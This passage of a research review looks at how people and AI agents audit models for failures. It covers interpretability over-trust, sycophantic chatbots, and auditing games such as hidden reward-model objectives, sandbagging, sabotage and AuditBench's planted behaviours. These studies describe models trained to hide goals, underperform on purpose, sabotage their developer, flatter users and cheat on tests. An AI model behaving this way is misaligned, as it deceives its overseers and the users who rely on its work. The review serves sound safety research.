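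It may be possible to record some of that judgement without putting it into rules. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool that uses a person's labels on a small number of online comments to predict how they would label many more. It then shows where the person would probably disagree with software that detects toxic comments. Seventeen people without technical training used it to audit one such system. They found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received less attention, such as the flagging of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The labels capture part of a person's judgement even if the person can't explain it, but the users still had to decide which disagreements mattered.

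Most of the people in these studies were not professional auditors, so we don't know how much professionals would gain from such records. An auditor trained in statistics would be less likely to draw conclusions from one or two pictures, and might need only the ideas from the records. An auditor who has spent years on one kind of bias might already have most of those ideas too. Other researchers have held think-aloud sessions with six specialists in bias, who are closer to the experts that companies would want to learn from.

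The distress that Kim and colleagues measured is another reason to keep good records, because if testers can reuse a prompt, nobody has to relive a humiliation to invent it again. People with the relevant experience would still have to read the replies, which can also be upsetting. *DisaBench* limited annotation sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators pass distressing categories to someone else.

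## Studies of how practitioners debug machine-learning models

Data scientists look for failures in AI models as part of their job, and they usually have more to work with than the internet users who audited Google Images. They often have thousands of examples with known right answers, so they can count how often a model gets each kind wrong, but they still have to decide which kinds to count. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *What Did My AI Learn?*, observed that data scientists had plenty of tools for analysing models, but nobody had a general theory of how people work out what a model has learned.

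### Surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment

Cabrera and colleagues adapted theories of sensemaking, including Pirolli and Card's model, into a four-stage framework for the work of data scientists. A data scientist first notices an unexpected output (surprise), then gathers related examples and sorts them into groups (schemas). They use the groups to form explanations of the model's behaviour (hypotheses) and finally reach a judgement (assessment).

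Later researchers interpret the last stage, assessment, differently. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes it as checking the hypotheses. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) place that checking in the third stage and treat assessment as a judgement about the model's overall impact. Their reading is more useful because it separates checking whether a pattern is real from judging whether it matters.

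Suppose a data scientist is choosing a model to write captions for a newspaper's photo archive. One model surprises the data scientist by describing a picture of a man shovelling snow as "a man skiing". The data scientist collects more winter photos and sorts them by what they show. The model's captions are right for dogs and empty fields but often wrong for people with shovels, rakes and hockey sticks.

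Two hypotheses fit these groups. The model may output "skiing" for any photo of a person in snow, or it may mistake any long tool for a ski. To test both, the data scientist finds 40 new photos of people who are not skiing and counts the captions that mention skiing.

| | Person holds a long tool | Person's hands are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No snow | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

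Both hypotheses are wrong, because the error mostly occurs when snow and a long tool appear together. If the data scientist had tested only people with tools in snow, the result would have been 8 out of 10 and either hypothesis would have seemed correct. In the assessment stage, the data scientist decides how much the error matters. For example, a newspaper in Sicily might accept it, but one in Norway probably wouldn't.

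Cabrera and colleagues used their framework to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text. They asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to pick an image-captioning model. The researchers concluded that the tool's workflow reflected the participants' thinking and helped them discover and confirm varied model behaviours. Rastogi and colleagues add that the participants sometimes fitted the evidence to hypotheses they already held.

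People who use a tool with four stages will tend to work in four stages, so the match between the tool and their thinking is weaker evidence for the framework than it seems. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 non-experts looked for gender bias in a captioning model, and the interface affected what they noticed. Those who could hide parts of a picture tested individual visual cues, while those who could filter the captions found broader differences in how the model described men and women. Researchers who record an expert's strategy should therefore also record which tool the expert used.

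### Groups of errors that look convincing

Sorting errors by hand is slow, so researchers have written algorithms that look for groups of similar errors. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these groups lead people to correct hypotheses. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photos, then ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of photos in which the model often missed an object. For comparison, they made other groups by picking the model's errors at random.

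Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 20 photos from each of 12 groups. For each group, they described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then checked the descriptions, which most earlier evaluations had not done, by finding more photos that matched each one and measuring the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if the accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that object in general. The researchers found enough matching photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

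| How the photos were grouped | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors picked at random | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

People could not tell whether a hypothesis was correct from how well it fitted the photos. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' groups.

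This is less surprising given that the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses the broccoli in 30% of all broccoli photos, and also in 30% of 400 photos of broccoli on pizza. Pizza makes no difference to the error rate, but the model still misses the broccoli in 120 pizza photos. An algorithm can easily put 20 of them in a group, and anyone who looks at the group will conclude that pizza is the problem. The group leaves out the 280 pizza photos that the model got right, which would correct this impression.

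Red teamers who save only their successful attacks can mislead themselves in the same way. If 20 saved attacks all use a formal style, the red teamer would need the failed attempts to tell whether the style helped or whether they wrote most of their attempts that way.

Three students looked at each group. All three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and each gave a different one for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams could use this disagreement by discussing several candidate explanations. They also recommend tools that let people test a hypothesis immediately and that retrieve examples that contradict it.

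The students could not run such tests, and some said they wanted to see more photos. Practitioners who can test their ideas would probably do better, but being able to test them may not be enough. Rastogi and colleagues watched six practitioners use AdaTest++, a tool that allows immediate tests. Two of them, who were looking for arithmetic mistakes, didn't save the questions that the model answered correctly.

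### Over-trust in interpretability tools

Data scientists also use interpretability tools, which show how a model arrives at its predictions. SHAP, a popular one, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a model that predicts income, it might show that a person's education raised the prediction and their age lowered it.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether interpretability tools help data scientists notice problems. They first interviewed six data scientists about common faults in their work, then built six problems into a task based on US census data from 1994. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, to imitate how data scientists sometimes fill in missing values. The resulting model predicted oddly high incomes for people aged exactly 38.

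Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two interpretability tools to explore a dataset and a model that had six problems. They answered questions designed to draw attention to the problems, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing one. Even so, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six on average. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, but only four questioned the spike at age 38, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three different names.

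Participants were nonetheless confident that they understood the charts, rating their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One admitted not knowing the reason for the spike but decided that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it clearly. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A few were more sceptical, and two used the tools less than they could have because they found the charts unclear.

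Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it, and they rated it about as ready for use as the other group did. One person who saw a rearranged chart used it to construct a story about education, marriage and income, and said that it "makes actual sense".

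People in Nisbett and Wilson's studies explained their own choices by thinking of plausible causes, and the data scientists seem to have explained the model's behaviour much the same way. The survey probably exaggerates the problem a little, because respondents could not explore the data themselves.

More experienced data scientists were somewhat less easily misled. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 experts and 11 novices thought aloud while exploring data about the passengers of the *Titanic*, with SHAP available. The experts began by asking what the data was for, formed hypotheses from that, and then looked at the SHAP charts selectively. The novices tended to let the charts guide their exploration.

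A novice could easily copy the experts' habit of writing down what they expect before opening the tool, but the study doesn't show that this habit improves results. On ten questions about the model and data, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices remembered more because they had studied every chart. The gap could also be due to chance, since individual scores varied widely and only 23 people took part. The questions mostly tested whether people could interpret the model's outputs, so the experts' caution may not have helped their scores. The researchers also thought this caution could make the experts rigid.

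Naqvi and colleagues had trouble finding experts. In their first round of recruitment, 400 people scored high on a test of AI knowledge, but most of those the researchers then interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted. Recruiting expert red teamers online is likely to run into the same problem, and a short conversation about a candidate's recent work may be a better filter than a written test.

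### How teams compare their ideas of a model

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They found that understanding a model often involved comparing the mental models of people in different jobs, meaning their ideas of how the system works and what it will do. The researchers distinguish people who build a model, people who try to break it, and people who use its results. These groups need to understand one another's expectations when they plan a model, while they build it and after they deploy it.

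For example, a bank's developer might see that a loan model rejects applicants who have changed jobs three times in two years and think this is reasonable. A loan officer might know that many nurses work on short contracts and repay reliably. Neither would spot the error alone, because the developer doesn't know about the nurses and the loan officer doesn't know how the model treats job changes.

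Hong and colleagues found their participants through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study mostly reflects how builders see these discussions. They also did not measure whether teams that compare mental models catch more errors. Still, the study suggests that good debugging draws partly on knowledge that no single expert has, which interviews with one person at a time could miss.

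Teams must also work out which part of a system caused a failure. *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering* draws on several years of observation at a large technology company. Developers there had to make sense of the software libraries they used, models trained by others, and how the product related to the customer's business. If the shop's refund chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the cause could be an outdated policy document, a badly written instruction or the language model itself. A developer needs to know the cause to fix the error, although a red teamer can report it without knowing.

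### Standards that change during the search

Before the refund tester noticed the word "received", they might have passed any reply with the right date. After that, the wording mattered too, so replies that had already passed might now fail.

Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of practitioners writing automatic checks for language model outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them decide on those criteria. Some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person sees, so nobody could write a complete list in advance. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier work that called the same difficulty "concept evolution" and found that it makes people's labels inconsistent.

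To deal with this, Rastogi and colleagues let their participants mark an answer as "Not Sure" and return to it later. Participants who tested a question-answering bot used this label for about six of roughly 47 answers each. In one case, a participant told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't fit the pattern in the question, which would give 36. The participant had to decide what the bot was supposed to do before they could say whether it had failed.

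Criteria drift makes strategies harder to record. Suppose a researcher's log shows that an expert stopped asking about late deliveries after ten passes. If the expert was checking only dates, a novice can learn little from the log about whether the wording was also correct. The researcher would need to record both the tests and the standard the expert was applying at each point. It would also help to have the expert regrade the first 20 replies at the end of the session. If many of the grades change, an automated tester that learns from the original grades will learn a standard the expert has abandoned.

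### Chatbots that agree with a mistaken debugger

Many people now debug with help from a chatbot, which can strengthen a wrong hypothesis through sycophancy, or excessive agreement. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) measured the effect of sycophancy on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student debugged two models, each with four planted errors, such as training data that contained ten times as many examples of one category as of the other.

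The students used a different chatbot for each model, and both chatbots were based on GPT-4.1. Another language model, which had the solutions, inferred which of the student's beliefs were wrong and passed that information to both chatbots. The researchers told one chatbot to support the student's beliefs even when they were wrong. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistakes. The chatbots therefore differed mainly in how much they agreed with the student, and the researchers did not set out to vary flattery.

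Before using each chatbot, students wrote down their own hypotheses about what was wrong. They then rated 12 statements about the task, six true and six false, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and rated them again after 10 to 15 minutes of debugging. The researchers reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief, and averaged the results. For example, a student who rated one true statement 80 and one false statement 40 would score (80 − 40) / 2 = 20 on those two statements.

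Students' scores improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the agreeable one. The difference was clearest for beliefs that were initially wrong, which improved with the corrective chatbot and stayed largely unchanged with the agreeable one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the main effect was on students' confidence in their beliefs.

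The debugged models differed more between the two chatbots. Bo and colleagues measured improvement on a scale from 0% (the faulty model) to 100% (a version with all the errors fixed). Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots similar proportions of mistaken questions and relied on both about equally often, but they relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one.

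Seventeen of the 24 students noticed no difference in how readily the two chatbots agreed with them, and students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed their own questions. Correction didn't always work. One student believed that a model was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones). When the corrective chatbot disagreed, the student ignored its advice and rated it as less reliable.

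The gap in performance is expected, because one chatbot had instructions to support wrong ideas and the other had unusually good information about the errors. An ordinary chatbot would probably perform between the two. The study also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, which gave the agreeable chatbot more ideas to support. An expert would start with fewer mistaken beliefs, but red teamers often investigate behaviour that nobody understands yet, and in those cases they may be no better than novices at recognising bad advice.

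The results suggest that starting with a hypothesis, as the experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study did, is useful only if something can prove the hypothesis wrong. Two of the students said they always ask chatbots for alternative ideas or for the weaknesses of their current ones. A tester could do the same, and also ask for a test that would give a different result if the hypothesis were false.

### Which debugging heuristics suit red teaming

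When developers know the right answers, comparing error rates across groups of inputs is one of their most useful heuristics. If a captioning model fails on 8% of all photos and 40% of night photos, the developer has a good reason to look at night photos next.

A red teamer can calculate the same percentages, but they mean less. A 40% failure rate on questions about gifts depends on which questions the tester wrote, and a tester who has just found a weakness will naturally write more questions that exploit it. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to write the questions about gifts and about other purchases in matched pairs, or take them from real conversations.

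A wrong hypothesis also does more harm in debugging than in red teaming. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that thinks its self-driving cars miss stop signs in snow. The company might collect thousands of snowy photos or delay its launch in cold regions, and either would be wasted if snow were not the cause. A red teamer who makes a chatbot reveal a customer's address has found a serious failure, even if they can't explain why the attack worked.

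Red teamers can therefore often skip the tests that would reveal the exact cause of a failure, and look for other failures instead. This makes sense if their job is only to find failures, but their records then don't show which features of an attack mattered, which anyone learning from them needs to know. Researchers who study red teamers may have to run those tests themselves, by removing one feature of a successful attack at a time and checking whether the attack still works.

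Developers who build products on another company's language model face some of the difficulties of both debugging and red teaming. They can look for the causes of a failure in their own code and instructions, as a debugger would. But they usually can't inspect the model's training data, and many of the questions their chatbot receives have no single correct answer. To learn how the model itself behaves, they have to choose inputs and decide what counts as a failure, as a red teamer does.

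## Auditing games: experiments with a planted flaw

Kaur and colleagues planted six problems, so they could report that their data scientists noticed 2.5 of them. Nobody can calculate such a score for an ordinary red-teaming exercise, because nobody knows how many failures the testers missed. Similarly, an interviewer can't tell how many flaws an expert's method overlooks, even if the expert describes it clearly and honestly.

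In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can then check the investigators' answer and review the search to see which step produced the first real clue.

### How researchers build a game

Papers usually call the builders the red team and the auditors the blue team, even though the auditors do the probing. The builders have to make sure the model has the flaw and doesn't reveal it when asked. They also have to keep their methods secret and decide in advance what counts as a correct answer.

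Some games include models without a planted flaw, so that an auditor who calls every model flawed will lose. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), auditors get two very similar models and have to work out which one learned a harmful behaviour.

A human team can play each game only once. After the team learns the answer, researchers can't ask the same people to search again with a different tool. They could plant a new flaw or recruit a new team, but the new flaw might be easier to find, or the new team might be more skilled.

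### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with four teams of researchers. The planted flaw involved reward models, which are AIs that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during part of its training. A chatbot that pursued only high scores might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

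The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as reward models giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. This was good evidence that it was pursuing high scores, since nothing else connected the 52 behaviours. The researchers also trained it never to admit to pursuing high scores.

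The teams first investigated freely. They then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded.

Some auditors chatted with the model and collected its many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. Asked about the chocolate, the model may say that it adds depth of flavour, which doesn't help the auditor. Others asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors also wrote the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, which sometimes led it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. These methods all produced clues, but none produced the full list of 52.

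The teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model to list as many of them as it could. In Pirolli and Card's terms, the documents gave the auditors a schema for the oddities they had already collected.

On the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that people can often match to concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features this activated, and found one that responded to text about reward models' mistakes.

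Anthropic's researchers first thought this method had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same sentence, found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the method may have worked without revealing any hidden knowledge.

An auditor who won this way could sincerely give the wrong reason for winning, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict, and a novice might then learn a difficult technique when a simple search would work. The researchers could discover that a simple search was enough because they knew which documents mattered and could try another way to find them. The autoencoder had an advantage in other cases. A search for the chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes, but features about reward models' mistakes were active while the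 model wrote it. By switching those features on and off, the researchers confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be this one. Stronger evidence that access mattered is that the winning teams relied on the data. The game is therefore a poor measure of skill, because the losing team could have been the best of the four. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

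### A clue the auditors did not trust

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to a team of three or four auditors. Two models were sandbagging (hiding their true abilities during tests) and three were not. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could not train the models.

They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Their stated confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded extreme answers, but most of their judgments were clearly wrong.

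Many of the auditors' false leads sounded reasonable. An AI tool that read the test transcripts flagged one innocent model's score of 49.9%, because a sandbagger might aim for exactly half. Another innocent model was a copy of the small, trusted model that the auditors were using for comparison, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors didn't know this and expected a bigger model to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

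The auditors relied mostly on changing a model's instructions to see if its score jumped. Some of the instructions, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the task, and the auditors assumed these would not help an innocent model. But innocent models sometimes improved too, and the auditors never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from a harmless one.

The team also had a deception probe, a simple classifier meant to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. It flagged Cedar strongly and consistently, but the auditors gave this little weight. Their caution was understandable, because the probe also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives. The probe didn't work at all on Oak, the other sandbagger, and the auditors' own checks correctly led them to ignore it there. An expert would have needed to know when to trust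 the probe.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They trained Cedar on one correct solution to a test question, and its scores rose so much that they raised their estimated probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They still got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would probably have exposed Oak, but the auditors had run out of time to try it on the task where Oak was sandbagging. Part of their failure was therefore due to the deadline, and because there was only one team, researchers can't tell how much was due to skill.

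Auditors do much better when a model has not been trained to hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two that had not. The builders had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. A high score in an auditing game may therefore reflect how easy the flaw was to find more than the auditor's skill.

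### AI investigators on the same model

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Trenton Bricken and colleagues, July 2025) reports tests of AI agents on the model that the four human teams had investigated. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can compare its results with and without a particular tool. This comparison is hard to make with people, partly because it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors.

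AI agents can also learn the answer in advance if their training data includes the published paper. This is a growing problem for the Marks game, which has been public since March 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a copy of the flawed model and its training data for other researchers.

Bricken and colleagues' investigator agent, which ran open-ended investigations with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Its main problem was fixating on early hypotheses. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. This is good investigation, but an auditor in the Marks game who stopped there would have found a symptom without finding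 its cause.

The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in a separate step, which raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴). Since the researchers ran many, the agents probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step often failed to select a correct answer.

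Three of the four human teams succeeded, but this can't be fairly compared with the agent's 42%. The humans had different levels of access, and Bricken and colleagues developed their agent on the same game they used to test it, which may have inflated its score. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were important to both humans and agents. The agents' fixation also resembles the confirmation bias that DeVos and colleagues saw in people searching Google Images.

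The agents also lost track of their work during long investigations in a way that people would not. Anyone comparing search logs would need to allow for this, because an agent that repeats a test may have a poor strategy or may have lost track of the first result.

A different agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel instead of pursuing one investigation. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that were only potentially concerning, and a person had to review them.

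### AuditBench and the gap between tools and agents

A tool that works on one flaw may be useless for another. To compare tools more broadly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, becoming peppier during a conversation, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

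The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It kept a research log and a list of possible behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues modelled this design on a thoughtful human investigator. The agent could submit up to ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 set-ups, for 11,648 investigations in total.

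Three of the tools were simple ways of prompting. The agent could have the target continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the agent had started. In an enhanced version of each tool, a helper model wrote a large batch of varied prompts and returned all the results.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three simple prompting tools | 34.5–35.0% |
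| The same tools with batches of prompts from a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent's success could depend heavily on its tools. One model gave Anthropic researchers only praise but behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely found the flaw through chat alone. Another tool let the agent have the model write batches of user messages, and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model.

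But a tool that reveals good evidence doesn't always help an agent that has it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs with the simple text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the opening of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed little.

Misleading output also drew agents away from good ideas. Targets altered by the honesty tool often reported faults they didn't have, and agents investigated those faults. The Petri summaries came from seed instructions mostly about sabotage. They helped agents recognise a model that agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone), but made them worse at recognising one that cared strongly about animal welfare (37 compared with 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only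 about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries.

In other runs, the agents had the right evidence but misunderstood it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An interpretability tool showed features related to programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. For the model that grew peppier during a conversation, the Petri summaries described this change directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

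### Whether the agents lack tacit skill

An experienced auditor might avoid all of these mistakes, because they would know when a tool is worth more effort, which alarms are usually false, and what to test after seeing an unexpected feature. Researchers could try to record this knowledge with the critical decision method, for example by asking an auditor when they last ignored a probe and why.

Some rules for weighing evidence are easy to write down. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that judges answers from models presented as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant whose name *AuditBench* also uses for its models. According to these instructions, a model with a real hidden behaviour tends to name the same behaviour repeatedly. The auditor should conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour only if the model's stated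 goals are scattered or generic and its answers show no consistent oddity. A human novice could use these rules too.

But the tool-to-agent gap has other possible explanations. The enhanced tools sent 20 or 100 prompts at a time, and the limit on the agent's work counted only the text it wrote, not the results it received. The agent therefore saw far more evidence within the same limit. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra evidence rather than from better judgement about where to look.

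Researchers may also overestimate how well a tool works alone. In one check by Sheshadri and colleagues, a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Programming competitions are an obvious clue once the target is known to cheat at programming, but an agent without that information has to pick the clue out of a long list of features. A second check avoided this problem by having a model guess the behaviour from the tool's output alone.

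The tools may have produced little useful evidence about the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool improved the agent's success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the tools' output contained no clues, better judgement about it would not help much.

A more capable model might also make fewer of these mistakes without any help from experts. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing game with flaws planted in records of AI safety experiments instead of in a model. A researcher carried out 10 experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five people then did 104 audits, each of a single record. They had 90 minutes per audit, could use AI and could run their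 own experiments.

The human auditors did poorly. In a random pair of audits, one of a sabotaged record and one of an honest record, auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged record about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have done so. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32%, even though it could not run experiments. Across nine AI auditors, general capability correlated strongly with success at identifying flaws (0.84). This suggests that Haiku 4.5's shortcomings in *AuditBench* came at least partly from limited general ability, although nine models are too few to establish a rule.

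It is also unclear how much experience helps people at this task. The auditors learned the right answer after each audit, yet they did not improve with practice. Among the 15 people with usable scores who reported their background, those with more experience of machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better. These numbers are small, and Shenoy and colleagues think people with more AI safety experience might do significantly better. Until someone shows this, researchers can't assume that experts in this kind of audit have a skill worth copying.

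Auditors tended to find different flaws. On the most serious flaws, three people who each spent 30 minutes on a record together scored 39%, compared with 25% for one person who spent 90 minutes. The 39% figure assumes that someone could pick out the correct answers from all three reports. The result still suggests that collecting several auditors' ideas about where to look could be more useful than describing one auditor's method in detail.

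### Planted flaws and real ones

The best strategy in a game may not work on a real model. In the Marks game, a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with the model, but auditors of an ordinary model can't count on finding such a set. *AuditBench* trained each model briefly and narrowly in one behaviour, which may leave clearer traces inside the model than a flaw that develops gradually. In a game, an auditor can also find a real fault that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

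Players also know that a flaw is likely. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half of the records were sabotaged. At a threshold of 50% suspicion, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If they flagged records at the same rates where only 1% were sabotaged, just 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged. Auditors working where sabotage is that rare would need to flag records much less readily, which players don't practice in the game.

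A better test of expertise would give experts and novices the same models, tools and time, and record them thinking aloud. *AuditBench* would suit this well because it has 14 behaviours, so each person could investigate several without knowing the answers. Researchers could then see whether experts find more of the behaviours than novices do, and at what point their searches begin to differ.

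## Tools that pass expert strategies to other people

Researchers have built experts' strategies into testing tools, although nobody has yet shown in detail how experts' searches differ from novices'. The best-documented example is AdaTest++, for which Rastogi and colleagues watched experts audit a model, turned what they saw into templates, and gave the templates to other people.

### How AdaTest works

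AdaTest++ extends AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). They built it because they observed that people can quickly judge whether a test is valid but are slow to write new ones.

The user begins with a few tests on one topic. A language model writes dozens of similar tests, and the tool runs them on the target model and shows the user the few that fail or come closest to failing. The user keeps the valid ones, and the language model imitates those in the next round. One user tested a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. The classifier correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. By repeatedly accepting suggestions that scored a little higher, the user arrived at "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated 94% likely to be positive.

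A tool can greatly increase the number of failures people find without passing on any expertise. AdaTest, which uses a language model to search for failures, contained no expert's strategy. Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an older tool for writing tests. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote every test themselves. Ribeiro and Lundberg credit most of the non-experts' gain to the language model's search.

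### From six think-aloud sessions to five templates

Rastogi and colleagues recruited six researchers, each with more than seven years' experience studying the effects of algorithms on society. Half audited a general sentiment classifier and half audited one meant for employee reviews, thinking aloud in sessions of about an hour. They started with a blank screen, then moved on to a version that showed some known failures and tried to build on those.

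The researchers identified two strategies. The first was to organise tests around prior knowledge of language models or of the subject. For example, one expert remembered research showing that models handle negation badly, and another asked for a list of controversial topics from Reddit. The second was to form a hypothesis from a failure and test it.

One expert found that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread any text that began with good news and ended with bad. Another expert formed a similar hypothesis from a sentence about employees who try hard but are always late. This expert wanted more sentences with the same beginning and a different mild fault at the end, and this inspired a fill-in-the-gap template.

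A tester could use that template on the wedding sentence by asking for 20 versions of "My best friend [good news], but I [missed out]". If the classifier labels most of them as positive, the hypothesis looks right, but the classifier might just not recognise missing out as bad news. To check, the tester would also have to test the second halves alone, such as "I wasn't invited." If the classifier labels those as positive too, the good news isn't causing the error. The template doesn't prompt the tester to run this check.

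The five templates all send requests to the language model inside the tool.

| What the template requests | How an expert might use it |
|---|---|
| Tests in a chosen style on a chosen subject | To find stereotypes about religion |
| Tests with a chosen phrase and style, plus an example | To praise an employee without any obviously positive words |
| Tests that fill a gap in a sentence | To describe an employee who tries hard but has a mild fault |
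| Tests similar to ones the user selects | To find more cases of a known failure |
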